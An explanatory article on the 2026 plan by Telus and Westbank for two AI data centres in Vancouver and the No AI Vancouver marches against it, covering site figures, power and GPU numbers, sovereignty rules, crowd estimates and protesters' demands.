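# The June 2026 march in Vancouver against planned AI data centres

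## What are the AI data centres planned for Vancouver?

On 27 June 2026 about a thousand people marched from the Vancouver Art Gallery to City Hall to oppose two AI data centres planned for the city. It was the second such march in five weeks, and a volunteer group called No AI Vancouver organised both. Telus, a telecommunications company based in Vancouver, and Westbank, a local real estate developer, had announced the plan on 11 May. The two companies wanted to convert an office building in the Mount Pleasant neighbourhood, put up a ten-storey building next to the BC Place stadium downtown, and fill both with computers for artificial intelligence. The plan also included a third site in the inland city of Kamloops.

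In mid-November 2026 Telus dropped out of the two Vancouver projects. Westbank said it was continuing with an unnamed new partner, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre*. The public figures for the two buildings predate the split.

### Chips, megawatts and sovereignty

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to run them day and night. Ordinary ones store files and run websites and business software. An AI data centre does the large amount of computation needed to train AI models and then run them for users. Training means adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until its output is useful. Telus prefers the name "AI factory", which BetaKit's *Steel, concrete, and code* explains as a data centre that trains, tunes and runs models as well as storing data.

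Vancouver's zoning rules don't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Both fall under "bulk data storage", which the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818) Text Amendment* (2023), a staff report on the downtown site, defines as an enclosed building that stores information on working servers. This definition covers a building that archives old email as well as one that trains language models.

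Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that first became common in video gaming. A GPU carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which suits neural networks because they consist largely of such calculations. The number of GPUs at a site gives only a rough idea of how much computing it can do, because a new model of chip can do several times the work of an old one.

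The other usual measure is the megawatt (MW), a rate of electricity use. Developers size data centres this way because the available power and cooling largely determine how much equipment a building can run, as Daily Hive points out. A load of 1 MW running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so 150 MW running flat out all year would use about 1.3 million. (BetaKit's report describes the sites as "generating" megawatts. That is a slip: they consume them.)

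"Sovereign AI" is harder to define. Broadly, it means AI computing located in a country and subject to that country's ownership and law, so that no foreign company or government can cut it off or demand the data. BetaKit reported that Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, described it at the May announcement as infrastructure that domestic firms build and domestic law governs, "free from the coercion of others". That description is a vague test of whether a particular building qualifies. BetaKit's *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* criticised Ottawa for avoiding a formal definition and letting separate policy decisions determine the meaning.

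The government set a firmer test only in late November 2026, in the new rules of a different programme, the $1-billion AI Compute Access Fund. The fund will pay up to 80 per cent of eligible computing costs when the customer buys from a Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled provider. The provider must be incorporated in Canada, have Canadian ultimate ownership and decision-making, operate its computers in Canada, and process and store data there. In *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, McIntyre (2026) treated these rules as the best guide so far to what the government means by sovereign AI. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) argued that they still fall short of the government's own standard, with data as the weak point.

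Those conditions do not cover where the chips come from, so the plan to equip the BC sites with hardware from Nvidia, an American company, would not have counted against Telus. Data was a more awkward subject for the company. The day after the announcement, Avi Lewis, leader of the federal New Democratic Party, objected that Telus uses American firms such as Google Cloud to move and store data. Telus said the sites would be under Canadian control, with Canadian teams managing them and providing technical support. Whether the Vancouver buildings would pass the November test now depends on who Westbank's new partner is.

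### The announcement of 11 May

Telus promised a "cluster" of three sites in British Columbia, growing to more than 60,000 GPUs and over 150 MW by 2032, in its press release (TELUS, 2026). It also gave reporters a breakdown by site. The table shows the figures BetaKit published and the opening dates Telus gave in May.

| Site | Power at full size | GPUs | Floor area | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
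| Kamloops (expansion of an existing data centre) | 25 MW | 12,500 | 215,000 sq ft (20,000 m²) | Later in 2026 |
| Mount Pleasant, Vancouver (conversion) | 26 MW | 13,000 | 100,000 sq ft (9,300 m²) | End of 2026, growing through 2028 |
| West Georgia Street, Vancouver (new building) | Up to 100 MW | More than 50,000 | 400,000 sq ft (37,200 m²) | Early 2029 |

Both Vancouver buildings would be cooled by liquid circulating in a closed loop, which would pick up heat directly at the chips and release it elsewhere without evaporating. Telus said this would use 90 per cent less water than a traditional data centre. The buildings would also send their waste heat to a district energy system, a network of pipes that heats many buildings from a shared source.

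#### Mount Pleasant

The data centre at 111 East 5th Avenue, at the corner of Quebec Street, would be in a 1977 building that Westbank calls M3. The building housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company, for more than a decade. Before the pandemic, Westbank planned to add three more floors of offices on top, according to Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026). The new plan would convert the office floors and two levels of underground parking to space for servers and their equipment, with a café or restaurant at street level.

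Sources disagree even on the size of this existing building. Daily Hive reports six storeys and 77,000 square feet of future data centre, while BetaKit reports 100,000 square feet. The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), the staff report on the project, lists three storeys above ground and two below. At the density Westbank applied for, the floor area would be about 89,000 square feet, but staff thought it could be as much as 125,000. These last two figures differ because the zoning rules count underground servers towards floor area but not underground parking. Staff had to estimate because Westbank had not given them detailed floor plans.

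The registered owner is 111 E 5th Property Inc., and Westbank applied on its behalf. Westbank told BetaKit that the site already hosts a data centre, which the project would upgrade. But city staff describe the site as an office building in an industrial zone that does not allow data centres. Westbank may have meant a tenant's server room. The conversion needed a rezoning, and council postponed that decision until after the October election, as Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* reported.

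The draft conditions require the owner to deliver the data centre's waste heat to the False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility, the city-owned system that supplies heating and hot water in that part of town, and to pay for the equipment. Before the rezoning can take effect, Westbank has to produce a study showing a workable way to do this. If the city's head of engineering is not satisfied, the data centre cannot go ahead.

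The original opening date, which Telus's release gives as 2026, looks optimistic. In May 2026 council had not yet voted, and after a vote Westbank would still have needed the heat study, a development permit and a building permit before the end of the year. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives the start as the fourth quarter of 2027, which would be more plausible but contradicts Telus's release.

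#### West Georgia

The downtown site, 150 West Georgia Street at the corner of Beatty Street, has a steam plant that heats more than 200 downtown buildings through 14 kilometres of underground pipe. The plant was installed in the 1960s in a two-storey building from 1950. Creative Energy, the private utility that runs the plant, was the registered owner of the land in 2023. Daily Hive describes the site as a Westbank property and names Allied Properties, a real estate investment trust, as one of the developer's key partners.

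Westbank has had three designs for the space above the plant. In 2020 it won approval for a 17-storey office building. The office market then weakened, and by 2025 the design was a tower of homes and hotel rooms with a data centre in its base. Early in 2026, Allied disclosed in a financial update that the whole building would be a ten-storey data centre. A separate six-storey pavilion of restaurants and bars beside the stadium seems to be the only part of the office scheme that remains.

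Permission to put servers there predates the AI plan. In July 2023, city staff recommended adding bulk data storage to the site's permitted uses. They acknowledged that data centres usually belong in industrial areas, but argued that this one made sense because the steam plant could use its heat. Six members of the public commented, and none was opposed. By May 2026, according to documents that Telus gave BetaKit, the downtown building had the municipal approval it needed, and only Mount Pleasant still needed rezoning.

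In early 2026, crews at the site were building new underground premises for the steam plant, which also serve as the foundations for whatever is built on top. That work began before the Telus announcement, so it does not show that construction of the data centre had started.

#### Kamloops

The third site is a data centre Telus already runs in Kamloops, where it proposed to install more AI hardware. It is the only site Telus has kept, though the plan is now smaller and slower. In November the company told Daily Hive that Kamloops would reach 20 MW by the end of 2028.

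### Which power figures fit together

Journalists have reported figures of 26, 40, 85, 100, 150 and 163 MW for all or part of this plan, sometimes without saying which buildings a figure covers. Most of the figures can be matched to the buildings they cover.

The site figures in the table add up to 151 MW, which agrees with Telus's "over 150 MW" by 2032. So Telus's total includes Kamloops, and the Vancouver share is 126 MW.

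The 85 MW is the electricity that Telus said it had already secured from BC Hydro, the provincial power utility, for all three sites. Telus did not publish how much each site would get. If Kamloops and Mount Pleasant came first and took their full 51 MW, 34 MW would be left for West Georgia, about a third of what that building could use. The remaining 65 MW or so had no announced supply in May. Hemmadi reports that British Columbia makes new data centres compete for power, with up to 400 MW on offer across the province in the first two-year round.

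Telus put the Mount Pleasant data centre's load at 26 MW, but the rezoning application, as summarised by city staff, anticipates up to 40 MW. The lower figure may cover only the computers and the higher one the whole building, including pumps and cooling, though 14 MW of overhead is hard to reconcile with Telus's claim that its system cuts cooling energy by 80 per cent. The 40 MW may instead be a ceiling or an older number, since the architects' plans on file date from September 2025. Neither document explains the difference. The 40 MW figure is the safer assumption for estimating the effect on the neighbourhood, because it is the one in the application before the city.

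*Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), a Globe and Mail report from November 2026, attributes to Telus a plan for some 63,000 chips and up to 163 MW at the two Vancouver sites. The chip count matches the table (13,000 plus 50,000), but the power figure does not. The two sites come to 126 MW on Telus's figures, or 140 MW with the higher number for Mount Pleasant, and adding Kamloops does not give 163 MW either.

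The three sites together would hold at least 75,500 GPUs, while Telus advertised "more than 60,000". The two figures are technically consistent, but Telus probably left Kamloops out of its total.

All of these figures are probably planning numbers. Each of the three sites works out to 2 kilowatts of power per GPU, so the figures seem more likely to come from a shared assumption than from separate engineering designs.

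### What Telus, Westbank and Ottawa each brought

Telus was to operate the data centres, buying and installing the chips and selling computing time to businesses, researchers and governments as its own cloud service. Its rival Bell instead rents out its new AI data centres to specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, as Hemmadi notes. Buying the chips is riskier. Some analysts told Galea and Castaldo that it was costly and that the hardware could become outdated and need replacing.

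Telus justified that risk by pointing to demand. Its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, opened in September 2025, and Telus says it has sold out. This is evidence of demand, but Rimouski began with 500 GPUs, so it is weak evidence that customers exist for 60,000.

Westbank, the developer, brought the sites, made the Mount Pleasant application and would oversee both buildings. When BetaKit asked Telus how it meant to fit data centres into such dense neighbourhoods, Telus passed the question to Westbank. The two companies worked together on Telus Garden, a downtown complex of offices and homes completed in 2015. Ian Gillespie, Westbank's founder, traces the company's interest in district energy to that project and describes the new plan as "effectively using every electron twice", once for computing and once for heat.

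The federal government became involved through its programme for large-scale sovereign AI data centres. The programme's official page, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, published by the federal innovation department (ISED), invited proposals between 15 January and 15 February 2026 for projects with a total planned capacity above 100 MW. The department said it would judge them on sovereignty, economic benefit, energy, Indigenous participation, readiness, performance and cost. West Georgia alone, at "up to" 100 MW, would not have met the capacity threshold, but the three sites together did. Solomon said that 160 proposals came in and that Telus's was the first he was announcing. Global News' *What are AI data centres?* describes expanding data centres as part of the government's wider AI strategy.

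A successful applicant receives a memorandum of understanding rather than a grant. In this non-binding document, the applicant and the government agree to explore how the government might help. The law firm Torys told potential investors in January that the call gave little detail on how such a memorandum would lead to support (*Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres*, 2026).

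### Was there public money in it?

The federal press release of 11 May states, "No funding has yet been committed or distributed" (Government of Canada, 2026). Telus's release gives no sum either, and says the parties were still working on the details. Hemmadi found no final deal and no disclosed terms. The government could have helped later by buying computing capacity for its own use, or through an existing industrial fund that has money for AI infrastructure. By November Telus had signed a memorandum, but Galea and Castaldo report that the terms were still not final.

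News coverage often made government backing for the data centres sound firmer than it was. One example is the headline of Nichols (2026), *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*. The projects had political backing, since the minister, the province's jobs minister and the mayor all spoke at the launch, but the headline could easily make readers think that Ottawa had paid for something.

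### The $9 billion estimate

The $9 billion economic benefit claimed by Telus is the most quotable of supporters' figures, but the least substantiated. Telus's release cites no study or method for it and does not give the number of years over which the money would arrive. The release also describes the figure in two ways. Darren Entwistle, then the chief executive, is quoted as saying that Telus is "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy", while a later passage says the cluster will deliver about $9 billion "in economic value to British Columbia". BetaKit and Daily Hive both reported it as "economic activity".

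The $9 billion could mean spending or economic value, and the two can differ greatly. If it is what the companies would spend, a good part of it would leave the country to buy expensive GPUs from Nvidia, an American company. If it is value created in British Columbia, somebody must have modelled what local customers would do with the computing, and Telus has not shown that model. The job figures, more than 1,000 in construction and 525 permanent, are more concrete but also come without a source.

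The estimate was also made for a cluster of three sites operated by Telus. Telus has since withdrawn from two of them, which would have used 126 of the 151 MW, and Westbank's unnamed partner may have quite different plans for those two.

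## Who organised the march, and what happened on 27 June?

The first march against the data centres took place on Saturday 23 May, twelve days after Telus announced them. Its organiser, Torin LaRocque, was an 18-year-old university student in Vancouver who had never attended a protest before, according to Vancity Lookout (2026), a local news site.

### Two people with posters

LaRocque had seen posts about AI data centres in the United States and worried that Vancouver would have the same problems. In *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver* (2026), Fishman quotes his reaction to the local plans: "if no one else was going to do it, someone had to". He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up paper posters and advertised a march on Instagram.

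Some coverage leaves Easton out. The Breach's *Inside the rising country wide movement against AI data centres* describes LaRocque as a "one-man organizing team", but LaRocque told Fishman that two people started it. Daily Hive calls LaRocque the founder, though he has described himself as an initiator.

The group first called itself No AI Data Centres in Vancouver, and by late June it was using the shorter name No AI Vancouver. The new name implies opposition to AI itself as well as to the data centres. The group had not changed its position, though, because its Instagram page was called no.ai.vancouver from the start.

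### The first march, 23 May

The day before the march, Daily Hive published the plan in *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026). People would make placards at Victory Square from 11 a.m., gather at Waterfront Station at 1 p.m., then walk down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island. The group's online petition had about 1,400 signatures by then.

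The marchers followed the route and then continued to City Hall. Reports based on the plan or on early coverage omit this last leg. iPhone in Canada's *New Telus AI Data Centres Are Sparking Protests in Vancouver* (2026), which relays CBC's reporting, describes the march as winding through to Granville Island. But Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026) and The North Star's *Proposed Telus AI infrastructure* (2026) both report that it went on to City Hall, and LaRocque described giving a speech there.

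Two politicians also spoke: Emily Lowan, leader of the BC Green Party, and Solomon Yi-Kieran, a city council candidate for the Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE). Sean Orr, COPE's sitting councillor, marched too but was more cautious than the people around him. CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) quotes him as wanting to avoid a "kneejerk reaction", while doubting that a data centre was the best use of scarce city land. When asked whether she saw any upside to the projects, Lowan laughed and moved on to her concerns.

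CP24 described signs about water use, corporate interests and "AI slop", a common name for low-quality machine-made content. The North Star, a left-wing outlet, reported chants of "Fund people not AI", "AI sucks" and "Evict Ken Sim". The last chant, about the city's mayor, had little to do with data centres themselves. But COPE used the same slogan as the name of the website for its own petition against them, so the coming election was part of the protest from the first day.

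One of the marchers was Guerric Haché, who had no role in organising the event and wrote about it the next day, as guerrichache, in *Yesterday I attended the first major protest against AI data centres*. The post recalls that the crowd stopped traffic on Granville Street, the Granville Street Bridge and Broadway. It ranks the concerns Haché heard that day:

- the social and cultural effects of AI, such as misinformation and damage to the arts
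- the environment, including the drought
- money and space going to AI instead of housing or health care

Haché's ranking differs from the news coverage. For example, the summary of CBC News' *Protesters rally against planned AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) mentions only water and energy. The ranking was an informal impression, and nobody surveyed the crowd, but it fits the signs and chants better than the idea that people came mainly because of cooling water. James Choi, a recent college graduate, raised both kinds of concern when he talked to The North Star, citing constant noise for people living near the Mount Pleasant site and the loss of entry-level jobs.

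Before the march, Constable Megan Lui of the Vancouver Police Department told Daily Hive that police were working with the organiser and would have officers in the area. Telus contacted Daily Hive within hours of the march to defend the project.

### How the group grew

By 25 May, two days after the first march, the group had announced a second one for 27 June. Its petition grew from 1,400 signatures on 22 May to nearly 14,000 on 22 June, and passed 17,000 in late July. A separate petition by COPE had more than 8,000 signatures by 10 July. None of these counts shows how many signers live in Vancouver.

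Haché, 36, had joined the organisers by the June march and became one of the group's main contacts for reporters. Another member, Alex Carson, spoke to a meeting of more than 100 people at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver on 8 July, according to Phan Nay (2026) in *Vancouver’s Growing Anti-AI Movement*, written for the online news magazine The Tyee.

LaRocque told Fishman in August that the team had between 300 and 400 people. He may have meant active volunteers or everyone who had signed up to help. Either way, the team was by then about as large as the crowd Haché thought had turned out in May.

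Organisers describe their supporters as politically mixed. Carson told the July meeting that people "across the political spectrum" saw AI as a threat, and Haché later made a similar claim to Daily Hive. This may well be true of the people who signed the petition or marched, but the politicians who joined them were a narrower group. Lowan leads the Greens, while Orr, Yi-Kieran and the mayoral candidate Stephanie Allen belong to COPE, a left-wing party. Posters for Allen covered the walls of the hall where Carson spoke.

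### The march of 27 June

Organisers changed the route before the march. In May the group said that the second march would start at Waterfront Station, go to 150 West Georgia Street, where the larger data centre is planned, and then cross the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. By 22 June the start had moved to the Vancouver Art Gallery, still at 1 p.m., according to Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026). The new announcement did not mention West Georgia Street. Organisers gave no public reason for the change. A possible but unconfirmed reason is that the BC Place stadium, next to the West Georgia Street site, was hosting World Cup matches that month.

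The region was also drier by the second march. Metro Vancouver, the regional water authority, had been at Stage 2 of its water restrictions during the first march, when lawn watering was already banned, and had since moved to Stage 3. The group mentioned the restrictions in its press release, but began with the complaint that AI companies had built their products on copyrighted work taken without permission.

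On 27 June, the marchers left the Art Gallery, crossed the Cambie Bridge and walked south along Cambie Street, chanting "no data centres". They finished outside City Hall, at Cambie Street and West 12th Avenue. Few councillors were likely to be at work there, because it was a Saturday and council was not sitting during the World Cup.

#### Who was there

No AI Vancouver had advertised four speakers by name: Lowan, Yi-Kieran, Allen and Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and president of the Canadian Animation Guild, a union. A photograph in Vancity Lookout shows Yi-Kieran and Allen outside City Hall that day with Orr, whom the group had not listed. It does not show whether the three gave speeches. News reports of the march do not mention Lowan or Pedreira, though both may have spoken as planned. Eleven days later, Pedreira told the Russian Hall meeting that workers could stop AI.

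The speeches themselves got almost no coverage. Reporters were more interested in the marchers.

#### What marchers told reporters

Chuck Wright lives with his partner in Mount Pleasant, two blocks from one of the proposed data centres. He told Phan Nay that they were worried about how much water the buildings would use during the restrictions, and about electricity use making climate change worse. Telus's measures to limit the damage did not reassure him. He was also worried about jobs, and about the province considering more hydro dams and more investment in liquefied natural gas as demand for power rises. He called these "half-baked ideas".

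A marcher who gave only her first name, Kiana, carried a sign about how much had already been taken from the land. It ended, "Do you really need the water next?" She told Phan Nay, "I hate AI," and said there was nothing good about it.

Wright and Kiana could agree on a chant, but they would probably respond differently to a better-designed data centre. Someone with Wright's worries about water and power might accept one that used very little of either, whereas Telus probably had nothing to offer that would have satisfied Kiana.

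LaRocque said the group wanted construction halted until people better understood the effects. Haché talked mostly about consent, and told Vancity Lookout that protesters felt the project had "been imposed on them".

Vancity Lookout also interviewed Mount Pleasant residents but did not say whether they had marched. One, a technology worker, had learned of the proposal from a city sign. She asked not to be named because she feared that employers might punish workers who criticise AI in public. If others in the industry share her fear, turnout at the march may have understated opposition among tech workers, although one anonymous interview is weak evidence for that.

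### How many people marched?

Nobody seems to have made an independent count of either march. The published figures are estimates by reporters and organisers, none of whom explained their method, and none of the coverage includes a police figure. The Breach and the trade site BTW Media, in *Hundreds march against Telus AI data centres in Vancouver*, also described the June crowd only as "hundreds". The organisers' figures come from Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (2026), published in late July.

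| Source | 23 May | 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| CBC News | Hundreds | – |
| CP24 | Hundreds | – |
| Haché's post, written the next day | At least 300, maybe over 400 | – |
| Phan Nay | About 500 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Vancity Lookout | More than 500 | – |
| Daily Hive, two days later | 750 | – |
| No AI Vancouver, in July | 500 to 700 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| The Breach | – | Hundreds |
| BTW Media | – | Hundreds |

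The attendance figures for the June march are fairly consistent. Phan Nay, who was there, put the number at "nearly 1,000", just below the organisers' range. "Hundreds" is vaguer but compatible with his figure. About a thousand is a reasonable figure to use if it is presented as an estimate rather than a count.

Estimates for May vary more. The lowest is Haché's, from before Haché became an organiser, and Haché described it in the post as deliberately conservative. Two months later Haché gave Daily Hive the group's much higher estimate of 500 to 700. Haché may have seen only part of a long procession, or the group may have had better information by then. Organisers' estimates also often rise over time. The Daily Hive article also gives a figure of 750, above the group's range, but doesn't attribute it to anyone.

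The second march was larger than the first under every combination of the published figures, but the size of the increase depends on which May figure is right. By Phan Nay's numbers, the crowd doubled in five weeks, and the organisers' ranges give nearly the same result. If 750 people came in May, the increase was about a third.

The coverage does not mention arrests, injuries or clashes at either march. Daily Hive asked the police about road closures before the June march but had not received an answer when it published its preview. The police do not appear to have issued a statement afterwards. An arrest could have gone unreported, but it would probably have made the news, since several outlets covered the marches. The group continued with a stationary rally on 26 July, which Haché said would avoid disrupting traffic, and Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more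 before(see below)* gives the schedule for another march on 3 October.

### Protests in other cities

The Vancouver march was part of a national day of action against AI data centres. Haché told Vancity Lookout that groups had coordinated demonstrations that Saturday in 13 other cities across British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario and New Brunswick.

Coordination was loose. The Council of Canadians, a non-profit advocacy group, promoted the day and invited communities to start their own "decentralized actions", according to *From The Ground Up* (2026), its notice for an online meeting on 25 June. LaRocque was due to speak at the meeting alongside campaigners from Alberta, Ontario and New Brunswick. Local organisers also had a group chat, according to The Breach, and about a dozen cities were running campaigns on a website that Nick Tsergas, a health journalist in Hamilton, Ontario,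 had first built for his own city.

It isn't clear who chose the date. No AI Vancouver announced 27 June within two days of its first march, so other cities may have adopted its date, or the group may already have known of a plan for a national day. LaRocque's protests inspired Anna Somers, who helped organise a rally at the Alberta legislature in Edmonton, according to CTV News' *Anti AI data centre protesters rally at Alberta legislature*.

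The count of 13 comes only from Haché, and news reports and notices name about half as many places. Miller (2026), in *National day of protest for AI data centres on Saturday*, listed two events in Saskatchewan: a panel discussion, protest and potluck in a Regina park, and a protest at the city hall in Moose Jaw. A public-sector union invited people to an outdoor town hall in Hamilton, according to PSAC Ontario's *DATA AI centres don’t grow in Ontario*. Both sources were published before the events. Vancity Lookout's report, published afterwards, confirms the Regina protest and says residents of Olds, a small Alberta town, and nearby communities joined protests in Calgary, Red Deer and Edmonton.

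Some of these communities were facing much larger projects than Vancouver's. In Regina, organisers held their fourth local protest, opposing a 300 MW data centre that Bell wants to build just outside the city. That is more than twice the 126 MW that Telus planned for its two Vancouver buildings combined. In Olds, Synapse has proposed ten data centres with their own gas-fired power plants, totalling 1.4 gigawatts, or about eleven times the Vancouver figure.

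Anne Pasek, who studies data centres and climate politics at Trent University in Ontario, told Vancity Lookout that the protests pointed to a "country-wide democratic gap". She argued that communities lack the information, procedures and time to judge data centre projects before they go ahead. This would explain why people in such different places protested on the same day, even though they disagreed about AI. Kayla Piccinin, who lives about 130 metres from the proposed site in Olds, said she was "not necessarily anti-AI" but did not want the data centres and power plants near her home.

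## What did the protesters demand, and why?

Opponents of the two data centres made three different demands, which news coverage often treated as one. Signers of the main online petition wanted governments to stop the project outright. Torin LaRocque of No AI Vancouver wanted construction to halt until people understood the effects. COPE wanted a moratorium (a temporary halt to approvals or construction) until governments had written rules. Vancouver's council could not have met all three demands on its own.

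### Cancel, halt or regulate first

The petition, *STOP the Vancouver AI Data Centre from being built*, dates from 12 May, the day after the Telus announcement. It is mostly about water, and it calls on the city and the province to stop "the AI centre". Although the wording is singular, one of the petition's sources is a news story about both Vancouver sites, so signers probably took it to cover both. Grace Barrett of Surrey, a nearby city, posts the petition's updates. In *STAGE TWO*, Barrett (2026) counted more than 6,500 signatures on 25 May, and the number roughly doubled before the June march. Barrett asked signers to write to members of the provincial legislature, the premier and the prime minister. The list did not include the mayor and councillors, who were about to decide on the Mount Pleasant site.

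To cancel the Mount Pleasant data centre, council only had to refuse the rezoning, because the industrial zone there does not allow data centres. West Georgia was harder to cancel because its zoning already allowed bulk data storage. Council would have had to remove that permission, or the city would have had to refuse a permit. It is unclear how many permits were left to refuse. In May, Telus wrote in its documents that the building had the municipal approval it needed, but a July council motion was worded as if the permit had not yet been issued.

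The province had other options because it owns BC Hydro, which supplies the electricity, and its legislature can change the statute that gives Vancouver its zoning powers. The federal government could withhold its support, but it does not zone city land.

LaRocque seems to have softened his position, or at least his public demand. In May he told CBC, "We should just not have any data centres in Canada, period," iPhone in Canada reported. By late June he was asking for a halt until people better understood the long-term local, environmental, electrical and financial effects, according to Vancity Lookout. The later demand is easier to defend, since hospitals and emergency services depend on data centres. But LaRocque did not say who would study the effects or how much understanding would be enough to end the halt.

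In the council motion *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure* (2026), OneCity councillor Maloney proposed that applicants pay for an independent assessment before any rezoning or permit. It would cover water, emissions, noise, heat and the jobs that other industrial uses of the land could provide. Staff would have had to report back on this requirement before council decided on the Mount Pleasant site. For West Georgia, Maloney asked only for "options to ensure compliance" before the permit, which suggests that the city had less control over that site. Council rejected the motion in July.

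COPE set the most demanding condition for ending a moratorium. Its council candidate, Solomon Yi-Kieran, wanted a pause until all levels of government had rules protecting the environment, data privacy, jobs and residents' heating and water bills, Phan Nay reported. COPE's petition also asked for clearer estimates of the buildings' environmental impact. It had nearly reached its goal of 10,000 signatures when The Martlet, a student newspaper in Victoria, covered the campaign.

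A city can pause its own approvals, but it cannot write federal privacy law or set BC Hydro's rates. If COPE's councillors had insisted on the full list of conditions, the pause could have lasted for years, because the city could not have met them all itself. The BC Greens' call for a moratorium, in *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres* (2026), was at least aimed at the provincial government, which controls the power supply.

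### "No say"

Guerric Haché's complaint that the project had been imposed on residents was partly about how the city had described it. Haché told Vancity Lookout that the city's early material on Mount Pleasant was "very short and kind of vague". It described the use as bulk data storage and did not indicate a large increase in electricity use or cooling. Many residents said they had not realised that this meant an AI data centre until the announcement in May. The city took comments for two weeks, which a resident who works in tech said was too short for people to work out what the project was.

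The city replied that both projects had gone through its standard process, with public notice, published documents and a chance to comment. It said "bulk data storage" was the name of the zoning category, and that applicants usually settle details such as power, cooling and noise later, at the development permit stage.

The city probably followed its rules, under which the public comments on a rezoning before the applicant has to explain what residents most want to know. This is an example of the "democratic gap" that Anne Pasek described. In Trent University's *Q&A* (2026), Pasek adds that cities, provinces and Ottawa each control part of the approval process, so residents struggle to find out who is deciding what.

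*Say ‘No’ to AI Data Centres in Vancouver*, What's On Queer BC's call to join the June march, complained of a "complete lack of public consultation" and said the projects had already been decided. Both claims were wrong about Mount Pleasant, where the city had taken comments and council had not voted. They were closer to the truth for West Georgia, where the public's chance to comment on data storage came in 2023, before there was an AI plan.

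Council did not have to hold a public hearing on Mount Pleasant, because the change fitted the city's official development plan. Staff recommended one anyway after receiving 579 submissions, according to *‘We Want a Role’* (Phan Nay, 2026). The article also quotes Kris Krüg, a photographer who runs a local technology network called the BC + AI Ecosystem Association. Krüg uses AI and thinks Canada needs more computing capacity, but he argued that the public deserved "a real chance to bargain" because AI now uses so much shared land, water and power. "It's not an anti-AI story; it's an anti-blank-cheque story," he said. His description does not fit everyone who marched behind a banner reading "No AI".

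### Artists' work and people's jobs

In a June press release, No AI Vancouver called AI the product of "blatant theft" from artists, writers and filmmakers, and said this was a particular concern in a city with so many creative businesses, Daily Hive reported. The legality of using creative work to build AI is still in dispute. Vancouver has a large animation and visual effects industry, and several people who wrote to council about the rezoning said they were artists or worked in animation.

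Telus's statement to Daily Hive did not deal with copyright. It was about the $9 billion estimate, sustainability and keeping sensitive data safe. (Telus had sent it after the first march, so it was not a response to the June press release.)

Ethan Plant, an infrastructure software engineer who lives downtown, made a better reply in a letter to council supporting the rezoning, which is in the City of Vancouver's file. He argued that a zoning decision is a poor way to control what customers do with computers, because customers and workloads change, while a city can measure a building's noise, heat and water use. Plant was thinking of surveillance and military customers, but his argument applies equally well to copyright. If training AI on an illustrator's work without permission is wrong, it is just as wrong in Texas, and the remedy is copyright law.

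The argument about lost jobs has the same problem. Without a data centre in Mount Pleasant, animators' employers could still rent computing elsewhere. Pasek notes that companies can train models almost anywhere, and that even the computers answering users' questions only need to be in the general region. Workplace protections against AI would do much more for animators than refusing the building, because they can bind an employer wherever the servers are. Eddy Pedreira, the animation union's president, had already fought for such protections in his own workplace.

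Supporters of the data centres answered the jobs argument by pointing to economic growth. Taleeb Noormohamed, a Vancouver MP and parliamentary secretary to the AI minister, told Phan Nay that Canada needs the computing power so that businesses can grow and researchers can protect their intellectual property. He may be right, but animators who lose their jobs may not benefit from that growth.

Protesters still had an understandable reason to target the data centres, because a rezoning is one of the very few chances residents have to vote or speak on AI. Many people in the province are also uneasy about the technology. In a 2026 Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 BC residents, 79 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up seven points in two years, and 65 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Six in ten had used AI. The reported results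 are about AI in general, so they don't show how many people opposed these two data centres.

### Few jobs, scarce land

Data centres employ few people for the space they take up. Even very large ones usually have 20 to 100 permanent workers, according to Pasek. Maloney made a similar point in the council motion, citing a Virginia legislative study, and warned that data centres could occupy scarce commercial and industrial land in Vancouver.

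Telus promised 525 permanent jobs across its three sites, an average of 175 per site, which is well above Pasek's range. Telus may have been counting people who would work elsewhere, such as sales staff and software engineers, but it published no breakdown. An opponent from Surrey told council in a letter that the Mount Pleasant site would have fewer than 50 permanent staff and would displace hundreds of office workers. The staffing figure is plausible, but the displacement figure is harder to credit because the letter does not say how many people still work in the former Hootsuite building.

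Many opponents wanted housing on the site. But the Mount Pleasant building contains offices and stands in an industrial zone, so housing would have needed its own rezoning even if the data centre had been refused. A downtown resident who works nearby instead wanted the land to stay industrial so that small businesses could use it, because the city had so little industrial land left.

Plant cited the same zoning to argue for the data centre. He wrote that data centres are industrial infrastructure and that this one would reuse an existing building, turn unneeded underground parking into working space and keep a restaurant at street level.

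The disagreement depends on what else would use the building. The neighbourhood would lose little to a data centre with 50 workers if the building would otherwise stand half empty, but a good deal more if workshops or studios would otherwise move in. Neither side offered evidence on this, which Maloney's impact assessment would have covered.

### Would the data really be sovereign?

Emily Lowan doubted that a large corporation like Telus could deliver data sovereignty for the federal government, CP24 reported, and Sean Orr raised similar doubts. Opponents who wrote to council pointed to the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities make US companies hand over data they control, even when it is stored in another country. Storing data in Vancouver does not protect it from this law if an American company operates the server.

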